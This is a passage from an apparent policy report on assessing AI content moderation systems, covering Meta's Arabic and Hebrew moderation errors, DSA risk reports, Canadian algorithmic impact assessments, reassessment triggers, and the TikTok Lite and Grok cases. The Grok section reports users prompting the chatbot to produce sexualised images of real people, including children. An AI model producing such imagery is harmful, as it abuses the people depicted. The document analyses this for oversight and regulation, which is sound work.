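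BSR judged that Meta's Arabic classifiers were likely to be less accurate for Palestinian Arabic than for other dialects, partly because it is less common. Meta had also trained them on the decisions of reviewers who may not have understood the dialect.

Other errors came from law and politics. Meta's rules against praising terrorist organisations draw on US lists, and they made no exception for praise of a listed organisation in its role as a government. Since Hamas governed Gaza, the rules barred Palestinians from some political speech, while Israelis faced no equivalent restriction. Violations also carried steep penalties. If Meta removed a post by mistake and the user didn't appeal, the penalty stayed on the account and could reduce the reach of later posts.

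A worker at an outside contractor, rather than a model, caused one mistake by adding #AlAqsa to a list of blocked hashtags. The worker had taken terms from a US Treasury list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade, an armed group. The block hid the hashtag from search, though people were using it for the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of the holiest sites in Islam. Users reported the block four days after Israeli police had entered the mosque.

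BSR published no error rates, and it noted that nobody knew what the right level of enforcement would have been, because Meta had no figures on how common violations were in each country. Wrongful removals per user can also rise because people post more or because the platform checks more of their posts. The finding therefore shows that Arabic speakers suffered more mistakes, but not necessarily that decisions about Arabic posts were less accurate.

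BSR found unintentional bias against Palestinian and Arabic-speaking users, but no sign that Meta had meant to favour either side. In a joint statement published by Human Rights Watch (2022), human rights groups welcomed the report but called Meta's censorship of Palestinians "constant and deliberate". The causes BSR identified could have produced the unequal outcome without intent, but they don't rule intent out.

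Meta has since changed a good deal:

- **Hebrew detection.** By the time of its 2022 response to BSR, it had launched a classifier for hostile speech in Hebrew.
- **Blocked words.** Contractors can now only propose new terms, and internal teams approve them. Meta (2023) said that it knew of no comparable error since.
- **Praise of listed groups.** In January 2024 it replaced its ban on "praise" with a narrower one on "glorification". According to Meta (2024), it also allowed more discussion of subjects such as elections and peace agreements.
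- **Arabic dialects.** In November 2024 it began sending posts to the reviewers most likely to understand the dialect.

In its final update, Meta (2025) counted 16 of BSR's 21 recommendations as fully implemented, including four completed by its 2022 response. It expected the dialect system to reduce errors but gave no figures from before or after the change. Outsiders can therefore confirm that Meta acted, but not that Arabic speakers now face fewer errors. Meta also dropped a proposal to track hate speech by the group attacked, citing limited resources. Without such tracking, a rise in antisemitic or anti-Muslim posts could go unnoticed in the overall figure for hate speech.

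Measurement in Hebrew may have been incomplete too. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Israel/OPT* summarises a report, based on internal documents, that Meta had no "policy precision" measure for Hebrew. Meta replied that it measured accuracy in Hebrew in several ways, including evaluation by Hebrew-speaking reviewers.

### What a test before launch can cover

Meta could have found several of the problems of May 2021 in advance. By listing its classifiers, it would have seen that it had none for hostile speech in Hebrew, and by testing the Arabic classifiers on a sample of Palestinian Arabic, it would have learned how well they handled the dialect. Anyone who compared the rule on praise with the politics of Gaza could have foreseen that it would affect Palestinians most. The blocked hashtag and the tenfold rise in cases appeared only during use, but assessors could have asked beforehand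 who was allowed to block a word and how many more reviewers Meta could call on in a crisis.

A platform can generally sample the languages, dialects and groups it already knows about if it can find people to label the posts, but this takes local work. For their Southeast Asian tests, Ng and colleagues translated English sentence templates with the help of language models and had native speakers correct the results. Other native speakers then checked 16,415 of the finished test sentences, and about one in six failed, for example because the wording was unnatural or the checkers disagreed about whether the sentence was hateful. A platform that only translated its English test would have counted many of the failed sentences as valid.

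The number of combinations grows quickly. Ng and colleagues used 22 kinds of test in four languages, with up to six categories of protected group in each country. That gives up to 528 combinations, without counting dialects, mixed languages or differences between speakers. Each combination needs enough labelled posts for a reliable estimate, so a platform has to choose which ones to test.

The sample can't cover events that happen after it is collected, or the reclaimed use of a slur that its targets reclaim later. Tests like *SEAHateCheck* also consist of short statements that are clearly hateful or clearly harmless on their own. This makes them easy to score but excludes posts like the one with #dyke, whose meaning depends on who wrote it.

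After launch, the platform can see which combinations occur, but only if it breaks its results down finely enough. The DSA requires very large platforms to report accuracy for each official EU language, but not for Arabic, Hebrew or individual dialects.

### Whether newer models narrow the gap

Better multilingual models and more local testing should reduce these differences, and there are signs that they have. GPT-5, for example, did fairly well on the recent Persian tweets in the *ParsHate* study. *Mod-Guide* (2026) reports that multilingual language models show promise in detecting explicit hate speech but often struggle with insults that depend on cultural knowledge. Its system is designed to supply that knowledge by retrieving passages from texts collected from minority communities and giving them to the model with the post.

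Tonneau and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that a gap between languages remains. They tested GPT-5.1 and older detectors on an ordinary day's tweets and found particularly poor performance in non-European languages. GPT-5.1 is now a year old, and current models may well do better. But a good score on a selected dataset doesn't show that they do, because hateful posts are much rarer on a real platform and merely offensive ones are far more common.

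Local testing can't close the gap by itself either. It can show where a system fails, but the platform then has to obtain new data, change the threshold or add reviewers. Meta's experience with Hebrew suggests that such repairs are possible once someone has identified the problem, although the company has published no figures on how well its repair worked.

Tonneau and colleagues estimated how many moderators different languages would need by simulating a system in which AI ranks tweets and people review the highest-ranked ones. For German, about 1,000 moderators were enough to prevent most engagement with hateful tweets. Arabic needed at least ten times as many because it had more tweets and the AI was worse at detecting hateful ones. With the staff that X (formerly Twitter) reported in 2023, the simulated system made a meaningful difference in English, French and German but left Arabic,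 Spanish and Portuguese "effectively unmoderated". The simulation assumed slow and careful review, so fewer moderators may be needed in practice. Even so, a platform that replaces moderators with AI at the same rate in every language is likely to do the most damage in the languages where its models are weakest.

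## What an assessment before launch can and cannot show

The platform that received the photo of pills sends posts that score between 0.70 and 0.95 for closer review. Suppose it wants a language model to decide all these cases without a person, and its staff must first work out what harm that could do. No single law prescribes how to do this. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), as Nahmias and Perel describe it, a company must describe a planned high-risk use of personal data, examine whether it is necessary and proportionate, and assess the risks to people's rights. Combining these requirements with the tests that engineers usually run gives a procedure of about seven steps, each of which relies on an assumption about the future.

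### From scope to sign-off

The team first sets the scope, which might be the language model alone or the model together with the thresholds, the drug rule, the reviewers and the appeals. *The Great Data Standoff* (2025) lists the factors that very large platforms can consider under the DSA: recommender and other algorithmic systems, content moderation, the terms of service and their enforcement, advertising, and data practices. A narrow scope saves work but leaves out side effects, such as a removal that also reduces the reach of the user's later posts. It also depends on everything else continuing to work as before.

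Next, the team lists the people the change could affect. According to *Click, Branch, Audit* (2026), a toolkit for such assessments, the DSA requires platforms to assess, case by case, actual or foreseeable harm to the rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Here the list would include teenagers who might buy the pills, but also patients who discuss their prescriptions and charities that warn of contaminated batches. If the platform later becomes popular in another country, some of the people affected there will be missing from the list.

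The team then writes scenarios, such as sellers switching to new emoji or the model mistaking a charity's warning for an advertisement. Staff usually base these on past incidents and the people they consult, so they are likely to miss kinds of misuse that nobody has seen yet.

For each scenario, the team estimates likelihood and severity, often on a scale from 1 to 5. Severity depends on how serious the harm is, how many people it affects and whether it is reversible. The team can multiply the two estimates to rank risks. For example, if it gives the mistaken removal of warnings a likelihood of 3 and a severity of 4, that risk scores 12 and ranks above one that scores 6. The scores are only useful for ranking, because a 12 does not necessarily mean twice the harm of a 6. Both estimates are also based on the conditions the team knows about.

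Engineers estimate some of these risks by running the model on held-out data, which are labelled posts kept out of its training. If the model wrongly removes 5% of the harmless posts and misses 10% of the violations in this test, the team can apply those rates to the posts it expects after launch. For example, if 200,000 posts a month fall in the middle band and 120,000 of them break the rule, the team can expect 4,000 wrongful removals and 12,000 missed violations a month. If a contaminated batch of pills then led to a wave of warnings that doubled the number of harmless posts in the band, wrongful removals would double to 8,000, even if the model handled the warnings as well as it handled the test posts.

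The test is also less informative about small groups. If only 40 of the harmless test posts are in Portuguese and the model gets two of them wrong, the measured error rate is 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 17%.

The team then chooses safeguards, such as sending all appeals to a person, limiting how many posts the model can remove in a day, and keeping a switch that returns the work to human reviewers. The switch is useful only while the platform employs enough reviewers who speak the right languages.

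Finally, a manager approves the launch and so accepts the remaining risk. The approval is based on evidence about one version of the system. When engineers later replace the model or change a threshold, the approval may stay on file even though the evidence is out of date.

### Nahmias and Perel's argument from change

Nahmias and Perel wrote before the DSA existed. They examined the GDPR and the Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019, a US bill that never became law, and neither was specifically about content moderation. Their first argument has four premises and a conclusion:

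1. Whether a post breaks the rules depends on its context, the time and the place.
2. After launch, the system changes as it learns from new data, and so does the meaning of what people post.
3. The two laws require an assessment mainly before launch.
4. Assessors at that point can examine only the system and the posts that already exist.
5. A mainly prior assessment therefore misses much of how the system will behave later.

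The first two premises are hard to dispute. At Xiaohongshu, a single policy revision changed the correct label for one in five posts. The third premise is less secure, because the GDPR also calls for a review when the risk changes, and Senator Cory Booker, a sponsor of the US bill, said the bill would make companies evaluate their tools regularly.

The fourth premise also needs care, as an example from Nahmias and Perel shows. A company trains a credit-scoring system on its employees' past decisions. Nearly all the high earners in the data are men, so the system learns to discriminate against women, although the algorithm has no fault. Nahmias and Perel conclude that evaluating the system in advance would not reveal the problem, which is true if assessors look only at the algorithm. If they also tested the trained model on men and women with similar finances, they could find the bias before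 launch. They could not find bias that enters with data the company collects later.

The argument therefore counts against relying on a single early assessment, and a platform could meet much of it by repeating the assessment.

### Why repetition may not be enough

Nahmias and Perel's second argument, which doesn't depend on timing, is that a wrongful removal harms other people as well as the speaker, because speech affects them too. They imagine Jane, a young activist whose posts about plastic waste inform people and start a lively debate. If a platform removes some of her posts, the combined loss to her readers may be much larger than Jane's own small loss.

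Jane's readers are unlikely to notice the removal. Each user sees a personal selection of posts, so someone who doesn't see her post can't tell whether the platform removed it or recommended something else. Jane may know about the removal, but she has little reason to contest it. An appeal takes time and may fail, or succeed only after people have lost interest in the subject. She may prefer to post again or give up.

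Some invented figures show how large the gap can be. Let v be what the removal costs Jane, V what it costs all her readers together, q the chance that an appeal succeeds, and c the cost of appealing. Jane gains from an appeal only if

q × v > c

but everyone together gains from it if

q × (v + V) > c

Suppose Jane's loss is worth €2, an appeal costs her €3 in time, and it has an even chance of success. Her expected gain is €1, so she doesn't appeal. If 5,000 readers also each lose 5 cents' worth of information, their combined loss is €250. Nobody appeals, even though the expected gain to everyone, including Jane, is €126, far more than the €3 cost.

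Only the platform has a full view of its moderation, and it has reasons to moderate well. Nahmias and Perel acknowledge that abuse drives away users and advertisers, and that some laws punish failures. Germany's Network Enforcement Act of 2017, for example, allowed fines of up to €50 million for platforms that failed to remove unlawful content. But these pressures mostly favour removal, and few advertisers would leave because Jane's posts had disappeared. Nahmias and Perel also warn that companies' self-assessments can be biased or misleading. Repeating such an assessment every month doesn't solve this problem, because the people harmed still can't correct it.

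A platform may still be able to make an honest assessment, even though this argument shows that outsiders can't hold it to one. Meta's precision samples, for instance, don't depend on complaints. The DSA's rules on notices and free complaints have also improved Jane's position, but her readers still receive no notice.

The argument also applies to some posts that a platform wrongly leaves up. A user who sees a scam can report it, but the people a hateful post targets may never see it if it circulates only among those who agree with it.

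### Four remedies

Nahmias and Perel want to keep impact assessment and add to it. The DSA now requires three of their four remedies in some form, though only from very large platforms.

| Remedy | What they proposed in 2021 | What the DSA requires |
|---|---|---|
| Periodic assessment | Before launch, then every few months or every year | At least yearly, and before launching some features |
| Public comment | A compulsory opportunity for the public to comment | No compulsory comment period |
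| Publication | Parts of the assessment public by default, with exceptions that the platform must justify | A public report after each audit, without confidential details |
| External audit | Independent and continuous review | An independent audit at least yearly |

The idea of public comment on these assessments comes from US environmental law. When a federal agency prepares a full environmental impact statement, it must hear from the public once when it sets the scope and again when it has a draft. The reasoning is that local people know things that the developer doesn't. Similarly, lesbian users could have told Facebook how they used the word "dyke" before it began deleting their posts.

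Consultation has drawbacks, though. A draft of the GDPR required companies to seek the views of the people whose data they used, but lawmakers dropped that general duty after a parliamentary report called it a disproportionate burden. Consultation may also deepen a dispute if people conclude that the company has already decided.

External audit is the remedy aimed at the second argument, because an auditor doesn't have to wait for Jane or her readers to complain. Nahmias and Perel accept that audits would not make a system fully transparent, and that all four remedies together might not be enough.

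### The case for assessing early

A system is easiest to change before launch, when the platform's engineers can still decide to keep copies of removed posts, record which version of the model made each decision, and send a random sample of decisions to a person. If they add these records a year later, they won't have them for the first year.

Some harms also cannot be undone. The Global Network Initiative, a forum that includes technology companies, academics and rights groups, warns in *Content Moderation, Human Rights Due Diligence, and Government Demands* (2025) that content may be irrecoverable once a platform removes it, even when it has value as evidence. *Wired* reported in 2018 that YouTube kept deleting videos of chemical attacks in Syria. Leaving a post up can also do permanent harm. People who have seen somebody's home address may remember it after the platform takes it down,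 and a correction after an election comes too late for those who have already voted.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the underlying problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies and users depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge recommended choosing options that people can correct quickly and cheaply if they turn out to be mistakes, because he didn't expect better forecasts to solve the problem.

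Much of a moderation system meets that standard, since an engineer can restore the previous threshold in minutes. Staffing is much harder to reverse. If Meta relies less on contractors and then finds that its models do badly in some language, it will have to find and train reviewers who speak it. Early assessment is therefore most valuable for staffing, long contracts and record-keeping. A platform can more safely try a new threshold on a small share of posts and watch the results.

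Stable tools such as hash matching also suit early testing, because the hash of a known file doesn't change with slang or politics. Testers can run a million unrelated images through the software to count accidental matches, then crop and compress known files to see how many still match. The results should hold for as long as the software stays the same.

Even then, the test covers only the matching. The list of files keeps growing, and the software can't distinguish a terrorist's upload from a journalist's. According to the Global Network Initiative, matching tools and keyword filters routinely take down lawful speech, including documentation of abuses. Context matters less for images of child sexual abuse, which are almost never acceptable to share. One participant in the forum's discussions thought that not using such tools at all would probably harm human rights more than using them.

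A last reason to test early is to have a baseline, which helps engineers work out why the error rate later rises. Suppose a system makes errors on 4% of a fixed set of labelled posts at launch and on 7% of fresh posts a year later. If engineers run the fixed set again and the result is still 4%, the rise probably comes from a change in the posts or in how people label them. If the result has also risen to 7%, the system has got worse.

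Nahmias and Perel add that an assessment makes designers look for bias and error, and may deter a company from building a system that couldn't withstand public scrutiny. How far this happens depends on the quality of the assessments organisations write.

### Canada's questionnaires

Canada's federal government has required an Algorithmic Impact Assessment for automated decision systems since 2019. The requirement covers public services rather than content moderation, but officials publish the completed forms, so researchers can study them. According to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, officials fill in an online questionnaire, and the score places the project at one of four impact levels, from "little to no impact" (up to 25%) to "very high impact" (above 75%). The level determines which safeguards the department must adopt.

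*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examined the assessment of a system that sorts applications for visitor visas. Only 9 of the assessment's 65 questions about risk asked for a long answer. The department described tests for bias, logs of changes and other safeguards, but repeatedly noted that the documents were not public. The system was rated "moderate impact", the second level. The department answered "little to no impact" to the question about people's rights and freedoms, partly because the system can approve an applicant's eligibility but can't refuse anyone.

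An expert review of the same system was more informative. Reviewers from the National Research Council identified the model as a decision tree, explained how the department had trained and tested it, and endorsed retraining it every three months. A published assessment could therefore describe a model that the department has already replaced several times, though systems at this level also require quarterly reviews.

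Das and colleagues compared these documents with what applicants wrote on Reddit. Many posts were about waiting, and one user wrote that the official processing time had risen from around 210 days to over 390. Other users tried to work out why officers had refused them. The assessment gave little detail on how sorting affects an application's progress, so it may have missed a harm that matters to applicants.

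However, the evidence for such a harm is weak. Only about 5% of the 3,227 posts were specifically about visitor visas, people who are unhappy with a decision may be more likely to post, and the study does not show that the sorting system caused the delays or refusals. An assessment of a content moderation system could be too narrow in the same way. A platform could rate a classifier as low-risk because it only moves posts down the feed and never removes them, even though it affects how many people see them.

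*Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) criticises another Canadian assessment, of a tool that reads employee reviews. Officials had to answer yes or no to questions such as whether the stakes were very high. The form contained little about why the tool might go wrong, so it would not have been much help in predicting errors.

Officials are supposed to review and update the assessments on a schedule and whenever what a system does changes. The government's own *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* (Bitar, Hall and Deshaies) lists periodic review and the timing of publication among the challenges.

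It is also unclear how many systems go without an assessment. The World Privacy Forum (2024), a research group, counted 22 published assessments by August 2024. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) counted 409 entries in the register of AI systems that the government released in November 2025. Many of those systems may not have needed an assessment, since 44% were still in development and most were for internal use.

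### Risk reports under the DSA

The DSA's risk assessments are more relevant here, because they cover content moderation at the largest platforms and are repeated every year. The first published round disappointed many outside readers. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* (2025) found that the reports largely lacked specifics about the data, metrics and methods that platforms had used to judge risks and countermeasures. When a platform reported that it considered a risk to be under control, it often didn't say what it had measured.

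They also could not easily compare platforms. *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026) examined reports for eight services from August 2024 to January 2025 and noted that regulators had given no guidance on which method to follow. Every service used a different method, except Meta's Facebook and Instagram. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, argues that the lack of a shared standard also harms companies that try to comply in good faith, because regulators may enforce the law selectively. It adds that critics miss a chance to improve the process when they ignore what the reports contain.

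In a study of the second round, the Civil Liberties Union for Europe (Liberties) and the European Partnership for Democracy (EPD) compared what platforms had written about elections and public debate. They found no relevant progress, according to Arning's summary for Liberties. Their *From First to Second Iteration* warns that the process may become routine compliance, and asks platforms to publish indicators that outsiders can use to check whether countermeasures work.

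The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL, 2026) identified five weaknesses in platforms' assessments. Platforms didn't explain clearly how they had judged likelihood and severity, took too little account of Europe's different languages and regions, and gave too little evidence for their claims. It was also unclear how consultation had influenced the results. Finally, platforms paid too little attention to fundamental rights, including the harm that countermeasures themselves can do. For example, a platform that removes more posts to reduce one risk should also assess how many lawful posts it will remove.

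The European Commission and national regulators recognised this double role in their first joint overview of systemic risks, published in late 2025. Scott (2025), in *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks*, quotes their conclusion that AI in moderation "may both represent a risk factor and a mitigation measure" and notes that they still depended on companies to point out problems. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Digital Services Act report lays out landscape of systemic risks online*, the overview highlighted tools that detect emoji used as code for drug sales, but more data on how well countermeasures work was still to come.

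This year's reports show that assessments can change quickly when regulators are specific. In July 2025, the Commission published guidelines on protecting children online. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) found that most companies now compare their practices with those guidelines, which they hadn't done a year earlier. Snapchat, for example, added to its assessment the risks of children under 13 using the app and of criminals recruiting children. Similar guidance on measuring moderation errors might make companies' figures easier to compare.

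Companies also now consider generative AI across all kinds of harm, whereas in 2025 most treated AI as an emerging threat. But Scott and Jahangir stress that the reports don't establish whether users are safe. For example, TikTok reported that it had labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year, about 70% of them automatically. It was unclear whether this covered all AI-generated videos on the platform, so the figure can't show how many TikTok missed.

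### Meta's automated risk reviews

Meta also assesses new features internally. For years, teams of reviewers asked whether a feature could violate users' privacy, harm minors or spread misleading or toxic content. NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (2025) reported, based on internal documents, that Meta would soon automate up to 90% of these risk assessments. An AI system would approve most updates to algorithms, new safety features and changes to how people share content.

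A former Meta executive warned that the company would be less likely to prevent harm before it reached users. Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and still used human expertise for new and complex issues. But according to documents NPR reviewed, the company was also considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US campaign group, objects on principle in *Does Meta Care About User Safety?*, arguing that reviewers need more than technical knowledge of a product. They must also understand who will use it, in what setting and whom it will affect. Meta has since described a more modest role for AI. PYMNTS's *Meta Deploys AI to Accelerate and Enhance Risk Review During Product Development* quotes the company as saying that AI "doesn't replace human judgment". In this account, AI fills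 in documents, finds relevant requirements and helps staff scan proposals, while Meta continuously monitors outcomes.

Automation could make assessment better as well as worse. An AI reviewer could examine every new model version and edited prompt, which human reviewers can't do, and this would answer part of Nahmias and Perel's argument from change. But Meta might wrongly classify a harmful change as low-risk. Adding one term to a list of blocked hashtags would probably have counted as routine in May 2021, yet it hid #AlAqsa from search during a crisis. Meta could test its AI reviewer on past proposals, including some that later caused harm, and compare its verdicts with those of experienced staff.

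### Due diligence that continues

Human rights standards have long treated assessment as a continuing duty. The 2011 UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights call for due diligence, the process by which a company identifies and addresses its effects on people's rights. They say it should be ongoing because risks change with a company's operations and surroundings.

The Global Network Initiative applies the same idea to AI moderation. After discussions among its members between May and October 2025, it concluded that due diligence "cannot be a one-off assessment". It recommends that companies build due diligence into design, testing and deployment, monitor their systems continuously, publish error rates and give users a way to challenge decisions. Under this approach, the platform with the drug-sale model would update its list of affected groups when it entered a new country, and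 revise its likelihood estimates when live results differed from test results.

Continuous due diligence addresses the argument from change much better than a single assessment does, but it costs more, and smaller platforms may struggle to find the staff. It addresses the argument about Jane's readers only if somebody outside the company can check the results, so the forum also asks for independent evaluation.

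## Which changes require a new assessment

A platform that retrains a classifier every week can't repeat a full assessment each time. It needs a *reassessment trigger*, a legal or internal rule that specifies which changes require a new assessment. Three EU laws and one UK law contain such a trigger, and each describes the qualifying changes differently.

| Law | Change that counts | What the company must do |
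|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 35(11) | A change in the risk from its use of personal data | Review, where necessary, whether it still uses the data as its assessment described |
| DSA, Article 34 | A new functionality likely to have a critical impact on the risks it has identified | Assess the risks before deploying it |
| UK Online Safety Act, section 9(4) | Any significant change to the design or operation of the service | Assess the effects on illegal content before making the change |
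| EU AI Act, Article 3(23) | An unplanned change that affects a high-risk system's compliance or alters its purpose | Put the system through a new conformity assessment, a check that it meets the law's requirements |

### How the triggers apply to moderation

Only the GDPR trigger depends on the risk itself rather than on something the company does. If an everyday word became an insult and the classifier made many more mistakes, the GDPR could require a review even if the company had not changed the system. The other three triggers would not apply. Yearly assessments under the DSA partly fill this gap, as does a separate duty in the *Online Safety Act 2023* (2023) to keep the assessment up to date.

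The DSA does not define "critical impact". Article 34, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, also refers to "functionalities", a word that fits a new app feature better than a retrained classifier. Platforms therefore have considerable freedom to decide which changes count, and auditors have advised several of them to write clearer internal policies on this.

The UK trigger is easier to apply to moderation because it covers "any aspect" of a service's design or operation. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, tells companies in its *Risk Assessment Guidance and Risk Profiles* to consider whether a change involves a new or different approach to content moderation. A change is very likely to be significant if it materially affects children or the safeguards the company adopted after its last assessment. A fairly minor change on a large service may also be significant because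 it can affect many people. Very minor or routine changes are exempt, but Ofcom sets no numerical limit.

If a platform lets a language model decide every post scoring between 0.70 and 0.95 without human review, this is probably a significant change under Ofcom's guidance, because it replaces a safeguard. Under the DSA, the platform could argue that it has only changed how an existing function works, although Article 34 lists content moderation systems among the factors that platforms must consider. Under the GDPR, the platform would probably have to review its assessment, because decisions that a person used to make would now be automatic.

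If the platform then retrained its classifier every month, it could reasonably treat each retraining as routine under UK law. Yet the hate-speech experiment by Xin and colleagues suggests that a single update can raise both recall and the false-positive rate. Nobody can tell from the type of change alone whether an update is minor, so someone has to test it.

### The AI Act's trigger and its timetable

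The AI Act has the most detailed trigger for a new assessment of the four, but its high-risk duties don't generally reach content moderation. They apply to AI in certain regulated products and to uses in the eight areas listed in Annex III, which include education, employment and law enforcement but not moderating posts. In 2023 the European Parliament proposed adding the recommender systems of the largest social media platforms, but the final law left them out. Some tools used alongside moderation could still qualify, such as an AI system that evaluates the performance of human reviewers, which could fall under employment.

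The high-risk rules do not apply yet. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, according to the European Parliament research service's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). Lawmakers postponed both dates this year, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that the amending regulation entered into force on 27 July.

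The trigger is still a useful model for moderation because it depends on what the company planned. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a change as a "substantial modification" only if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the original assessment, and the change either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from a Brussels think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, shows how hard it can be to decide whether a change is substantial. In one of its examples, an employer uses AI to rank job applicants. The employer might retrain the system on the past year's applications, lower the score an applicant needs for the shortlist, or receive a supplier's update that replaces the underlying model. All three changes could affect who gets an interview, and all have close equivalents in moderation.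 Whether any of them is substantial may depend on how broadly the provider described future changes in its first assessment, which gives providers a reason to describe them as broadly as they can.

### TikTok Lite

The DSA's trigger for a new assessment had an early test in April 2024, when TikTok launched a reward programme in its TikTok Lite app in France and Spain. Adults could earn points by watching videos, liking posts, following creators or inviting friends, and exchange the points for rewards such as gift vouchers.

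The European Commission considered this the kind of feature that a platform must assess before launch. It asked TikTok for the risk assessment, and TikTok missed the deadline. On 22 April the Commission opened formal proceedings and said it intended to suspend the programme during the investigation. It was concerned that paying people to watch and like videos could be addictive, especially for children, and doubted that TikTok's age checks would keep them out. TikTok replied that the rewards were not available to under-18s and that it limited how much users could earn each day by watching videos.

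Two days later, TikTok voluntarily suspended the rewards. In August 2024 it made a binding commitment to withdraw the programme from the EU permanently and not to launch another that would circumvent the withdrawal. Albert's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* cites the withdrawal as an example of what can happen when a platform overlooks the prior assessment.

The case took less than four months, which is fast for a regulator. But it ended with a commitment from TikTok rather than a finding that the company had broken the law, so it did not establish how large an impact has to be to count as critical.

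### Grok

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of X could ask Grok, an AI chatbot built into the platform, to alter photos of real people. Some used it to undress people, including children, or put them in sexualised positions. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more, citing the Center for Countering Digital Hate.

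By then, X had been subject to the DSA's yearly assessments for more than two years. Vergnolle, a legal scholar, found that none of X's three annual reports mentioned or assessed Grok as a potential risk. Article 34 covers a platform's service and its "related systems". Vergnolle examined the legal and technical links between X and Grok and concluded that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have assessed it in either case.

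One of the reports did discuss child sexual abuse material, which it called a "highly adversarial area", but it rated the spread of such material as low-risk because X considered its controls adequate. Vergnolle found that X's reports treated protecting minors mostly as a matter of checking ages and limiting children's access to the platform. That approach does little to protect a child whose photo someone else uploads.

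In January 2026, the Commission opened a formal investigation into whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions to the platform, and whether it had to give the Commission a separate risk assessment before deploying them. The investigation could therefore clarify what "critical impact" means, which the TikTok case left open.

X said in January that it had zero tolerance for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity, and had introduced measures to stop Grok from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing. The statement addresses the complaint about safeguards, but not whether X should have assessed Grok beforehand. As Scott and Jahangir found, X's 2026 risk report acknowledges that AI features can make "synthetic intimate imagery" cheaper to produce, but the report treats this mostly as a risk from content made elsewhere.

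Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their explicit consent, according to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. Vergnolle questions whether new bans are the best response when regulators could enforce existing rules more vigorously. Slaughter and May's *Lessons in online safety* reports that in the UK, Ofcom plans to check whether companies assess risks before they add generative AI.

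### What the two cases mean for moderation

TikTok Lite's programme was a reward feature and Grok is a generative tool. Neither is a moderation classifier, so the cases don't show how the Commission would treat a retrained model or a new threshold. They do show two ways a trigger for a new assessment can fail.

TikTok saw no need for the kind of prior assessment the Commission wanted, or at least did not produce one in time. The Commission could step in within weeks because anyone in France or Spain could download the app and see the rewards. Outsiders cannot see when a platform changes a threshold, so if the platform wrongly decides that such a change needs no assessment, a regulator may never learn of the decision.

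X's reports point to a problem of scope, since a trigger is useless if the company treats the changed system as outside the assessment. A platform could make the same mistake with a moderation model it rents from a supplier or shares with a sister company. Grok also changed the posts that X had to moderate. Even if X's software for detecting abusive images had stayed the same, anyone assessing it needed to know that users could now make such images on the platform itself.

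### Approving changes in advance

Medical device regulators have long faced a similar problem, because software makers want to improve their products after approval. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) now lets makers submit a *predetermined change control plan* for approval along with the device. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should describe the changes the maker intends to make, how it will develop, test and introduce them, and what effects they could have. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker doesn't need to apply again for each change in it. Changes outside the plan may still need a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

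Suppose a company sells software that flags possible strokes on brain scans. Its plan could allow retraining on scans from new hospitals, as long as each new version finds at least as many strokes in a set of test scans as the approved version and raises no more false alarms. The company could then retrain several times without returning to the FDA, but it could not use the plan to make the software look for tumours.

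Similarly, according to *Recital 128* of the AI Act, changes to a system that keeps learning after launch are not substantial modifications if the provider determined and assessed them in advance.

No regulator runs such a scheme for content moderation, but a platform could write a plan of its own. For the platform that removes drug sales, it might look like this, with invented limits:

| Permitted change | Required test | Limit | Rollback |
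|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain the classifier under the same rule | Run old and new versions on a fixed set of labelled posts and on a recent random sample | In each major language, recall at most 3 points below the baseline and false-positive rate at most a tenth above it | Restore the previous classifier |
| Move the lower threshold | Apply the new threshold to last week's posts | Keep it between 0.65 and 0.75, and send reviewers no more posts than they can handle | Restore the previous threshold |
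| Reword the prompt without changing the rule | Run each wording several times on the same posts | Decisions differ little more between wordings than between runs of the same wording | Restore the previous prompt |
| Accept a supplier's new language model | Run it alongside the old model before it makes any decisions | The same error limits as for retraining | Return to the old model or, if the supplier has withdrawn it, to human reviewers |

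The plan also has to list the changes it does not permit. Here those would include a new rule, a harsher penalty, a new language and less human review, any of which would require a new assessment.

After a platform rolls back to an earlier model version, posts that the faulty version removed stay down, and any penalties remain, until the platform uses its records of model versions to find the affected posts and decide them again. The rollback plan should include this review and name the person who can order a rollback and the result that requires one. Otherwise, engineers may spend days trying to repair a model they could have replaced in minutes.

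The required test should measure final decisions as well as the classifier's scores, because testing each component separately can miss problems in how they work together. CERRE gives the example of a hospital where one AI system rates patients' risk before surgery and another uses that rating to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. An update that makes the first system more accurate can make the alarms less reliable, even though the second system has not changed. In moderation, a retrained classifier might score every post 0.02 higher than before. Posts that used to score 0.94 and go for closer review would now score 0.96, and the platform would remove them automatically.

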